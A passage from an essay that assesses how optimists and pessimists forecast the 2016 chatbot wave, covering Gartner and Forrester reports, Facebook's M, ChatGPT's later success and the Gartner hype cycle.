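His forecast was also easy to get right, because most hard problems are still unsolved a year later. Someone who knew nothing about M could have made the same prediction. His reasoning deserves more credit than the prediction itself, because he identified the difficulty that later made M fail.

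*The State Of Chatbots* (Ask, Facemire and Hogan, 2016), a report from Gartner's competitor Forrester, reached a similar conclusion by looking closely at the bots. The 1-800-Flowers bot forgot a returning customer's details, even though they were visible earlier in the conversation. Spring's shopping bot told people to type "go shopping" and did not accept "shop". Ask and colleagues judged that most bots made customers work harder than an app or a website did. They advised companies to wait or run a small trial, beginning with narrow tasks that needed no AI and keeping people as a backup. A month earlier, Marcus himself had called bots overhyped. The information needed for a sober forecast was therefore available in 2016, a year before Gartner published its spending forecast.

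### Where the optimists went wrong

Demonstrations misled people because the presenters knew which sentences would work. In 2016, Google illustrated its Assistant with someone who asks what is on at the cinema, mentions bringing the kids, and has the assistant buy tickets for *The Jungle Book*. An audience that watches one rehearsed order doesn't see the small errors that add up over real orders.

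People also credited software with human work, such as that of M's trainers. Ask and colleagues pointed out that people also did "the heavy lifting" behind the airline KLM's customer service on Messenger. Even marketers couldn't always tell bots from people. After complaining on Twitter about the air conditioning on a late train, Burch assumed that a bot was answering, but then decided it was probably an overworked employee.

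Counting bots made the wave look more successful than it was. Even Ask and colleagues noted that Messenger had gained 18,000 bots by July 2016, and that Apple had needed more than seven months to reach that many apps. They reported that Kik's 200 million registered users had exchanged 350 million messages with bots in seven months, which is fewer than two messages per registered user, including the bots' replies.

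Another mistake was to extrapolate from the easiest requests. Gartner's 2023 survey found that customers who used a chatbot at some stage resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. A company that tried its bot on returns first could easily have overestimated how well it would handle other requests. Gartner's 2018 forecast similarly cited organisations that had cut enquiries by "up to 70 percent", which gives the best result but not the typical one.

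Forecasts based on short trends were just as unreliable. Gartner said people were starting to use fewer apps and called this "the beginning of the post-app era". It cited a survey in which 33% of respondents used six to ten apps a month at the end of 2016, down 6.2% from a year earlier. That drop alone doesn't show that people were using fewer apps, since some who left the group may have started using more than ten. Meisel's forecast required revenue to roughly triple every year for four years.

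Surveys of what customers want can also mislead. Gartner (2026) reported that 49% of customers would have been willing to use a company's chatbot in their latest service contact if the company had offered one, but only 7% had used one. Some of the gap must come from companies that had no chatbot. Gartner's analyst, Eric Keller, blamed bad experiences, and only 27% of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

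Finally, many forecasters sold advice, tools or platforms. Grudin compares the bot wave to a gold rush, in which the shopkeepers who supplied the miners did better than most of the miners. Goasduff's *Chatbots Will Appeal to Modern Workers* reports Gartner's forecast that 70% of white-collar workers would use conversational platforms every day by 2022, along with a rise of more than 160% in its clients' interest. But clients may have become interested in bots because Gartner told them that bots were the future.

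Forecasters also faced few consequences for being wrong. In 2022, after the deadline for the spending forecast had passed, CXM Today wrote that Gartner expected much the same thing within two years. A commercial motive can't fully explain the forecasts, though, because Forrester also sold advice, and its analysts told companies it was safe to wait.

### The opposite mistake

By 2017 some of the people closest to the technology had become pessimistic. According to Big Medium, Landowski, who led Facebook's assistant M, said of the software M needed, "Sometimes we say this is three years, or five years", but added that it might be ten or more. Wired declared chatbots dead in January 2018, when Facebook closed M.

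Katz's doubts went further because they concerned the methods. In his March 2019 interview with Knight, he called assistants like Siri "incredibly stupid" and said that machine learning, however good, would not solve "the problem of real understanding". He argued that babies learn language while seeing and touching the world, not by being left in a crib with an encyclopedia. He thought progress would come from studying how people learn.

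Knight also asked Katz about GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had announced the month before and trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word. Katz found its output very impressive but wasn't sure what anyone could learn from it. GPT-2 was an early version of the technology behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three years and eight months after the interview.

Others accepted that language models could hold a conversation but doubted that businesses could use them. After Facebook released Blender in 2020, an interviewee told Built In that such bots were too expensive to build as business tools and gave inconsistent answers. The interviewee was right about the inconsistency but overlooked the possibility that one company would build a model and rent it to everyone else, as OpenAI was soon doing for a fraction of a cent per answer.

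The pessimists had seen one method fail and concluded that the goal was far away, which follows only if every other method would fail for the same reason. The bots of 2016 failed because they could not handle rare requests, but language models did not share that weakness. Etzioni's argument about open-ended requests was sound for the methods of 2015 over one year, but not for the decade that followed.

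Facebook researcher Jason Weston avoided this mistake in 2017, the year the transformer appeared. He blamed missing research, which left open how soon that research might be done.

### Which doubts ChatGPT refuted

Wired was right that the excitement of 2016 was over and wrong about chatbots in general, as ChatGPT showed less than five years later.

Landowski's estimate of "ten years or more" was too long for software that only had to understand requests. ChatGPT could understand almost any ordinary request five years and seven months after he spoke. But M was also supposed to carry out the requests, and ten years was a good guess for a full assistant. Models became reliable at simulated customer-service tasks only around 2025, and Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, more than nine years after Landowski's remark. Zuckerberg had been more patient than his conference speech suggested, since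 Ask and colleagues quote him as saying that Facebook was at the start of "a 10-year journey".

Katz gave the example of a book that won't fit in the red box because it is too small. Here "it" means the box, but if the speaker says "too big", "it" means the book. Katz said that working out which is meant often takes a deep understanding of the world, which machines did not have. He was right about the assistants of 2019. But ChatGPT could usually work out such sentences after learning from text and human feedback, without handling physical objects. A machine therefore doesn't need a child's kind of experience to use language this well.

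Human feedback was an important addition, but most of what ChatGPT knew still came from predicting text. Human feedback was probably not the new approach Katz had asked for, since it did not come from neuroscience or the study of children.

ChatGPT did not disprove Katz's observation that children learn language differently, or his low opinion of Siri and Alexa as they were then. People still dispute whether language models really understand, partly because they disagree about what would count as evidence. If Katz meant that machines trained this way could never do work that requires intelligence, he was wrong.

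ChatGPT's release did not disprove the doubts about companies' own bots either. Gartner (2026) found that customers' use of these bots had not changed significantly since 2022, although the technology had improved greatly. Customers were about three times as likely to take a service problem to a general AI tool such as ChatGPT than to a company's bot. Among customers who used generative AI, 58% had used it to complete a task for them, so they were not avoiding AI in general. Keller thought the companies' disappointing results had less to do with the technology than with customers' expectations, because many company bots still only answered questions.

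### Does the bot wave support the idea of a hype cycle?

In Gartner's hype cycle, expectations for a new technology rise to a peak, collapse into a trough, and then climb gradually to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for. The first half of the cycle fits the bots well, since expectations peaked in spring 2016 and were in a trough by early 2018.

The second half depends on what counts as the technology. ChatGPT took chatbots in general far above their old peak, but it used a different method and the rise was not gradual. Use of the bots companies run for their customers was about as low in 2026 as in early 2023. The press lost interest in 2018, yet Gartner (2020) still listed chatbots among the customer-service technologies gaining significant attention. The curve can fit all of these histories because it has no dates or units.

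People study the bot wave because it stalled, so it is also no guide to how often excitement about a technology ends in disappointment. Someone looking for a stalled technology would find one whether 20 or 80 of every 100 hyped technologies stall, so finding one is no evidence for the higher rate.

A fair test of the forecasts would start from a list made before the outcomes were known. Gartner's October 2016 predictions would be a small start, since they include shopping in augmented reality, browsing the web without a screen and brands abandoning their apps. A researcher would need many such lists, and a rule for what counts as success, to draw general conclusions.

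Grudin recalls that in 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, and that Eliza, Siri and M each caused a sensation and then disappointed people. But he chose these examples knowing how they had turned out. In 2023 he asked whether language models would follow the same path of an explosive start, a plateau and elusive revenue. Two and a half years later ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so at least in popularity it had not followed the earlier bots.
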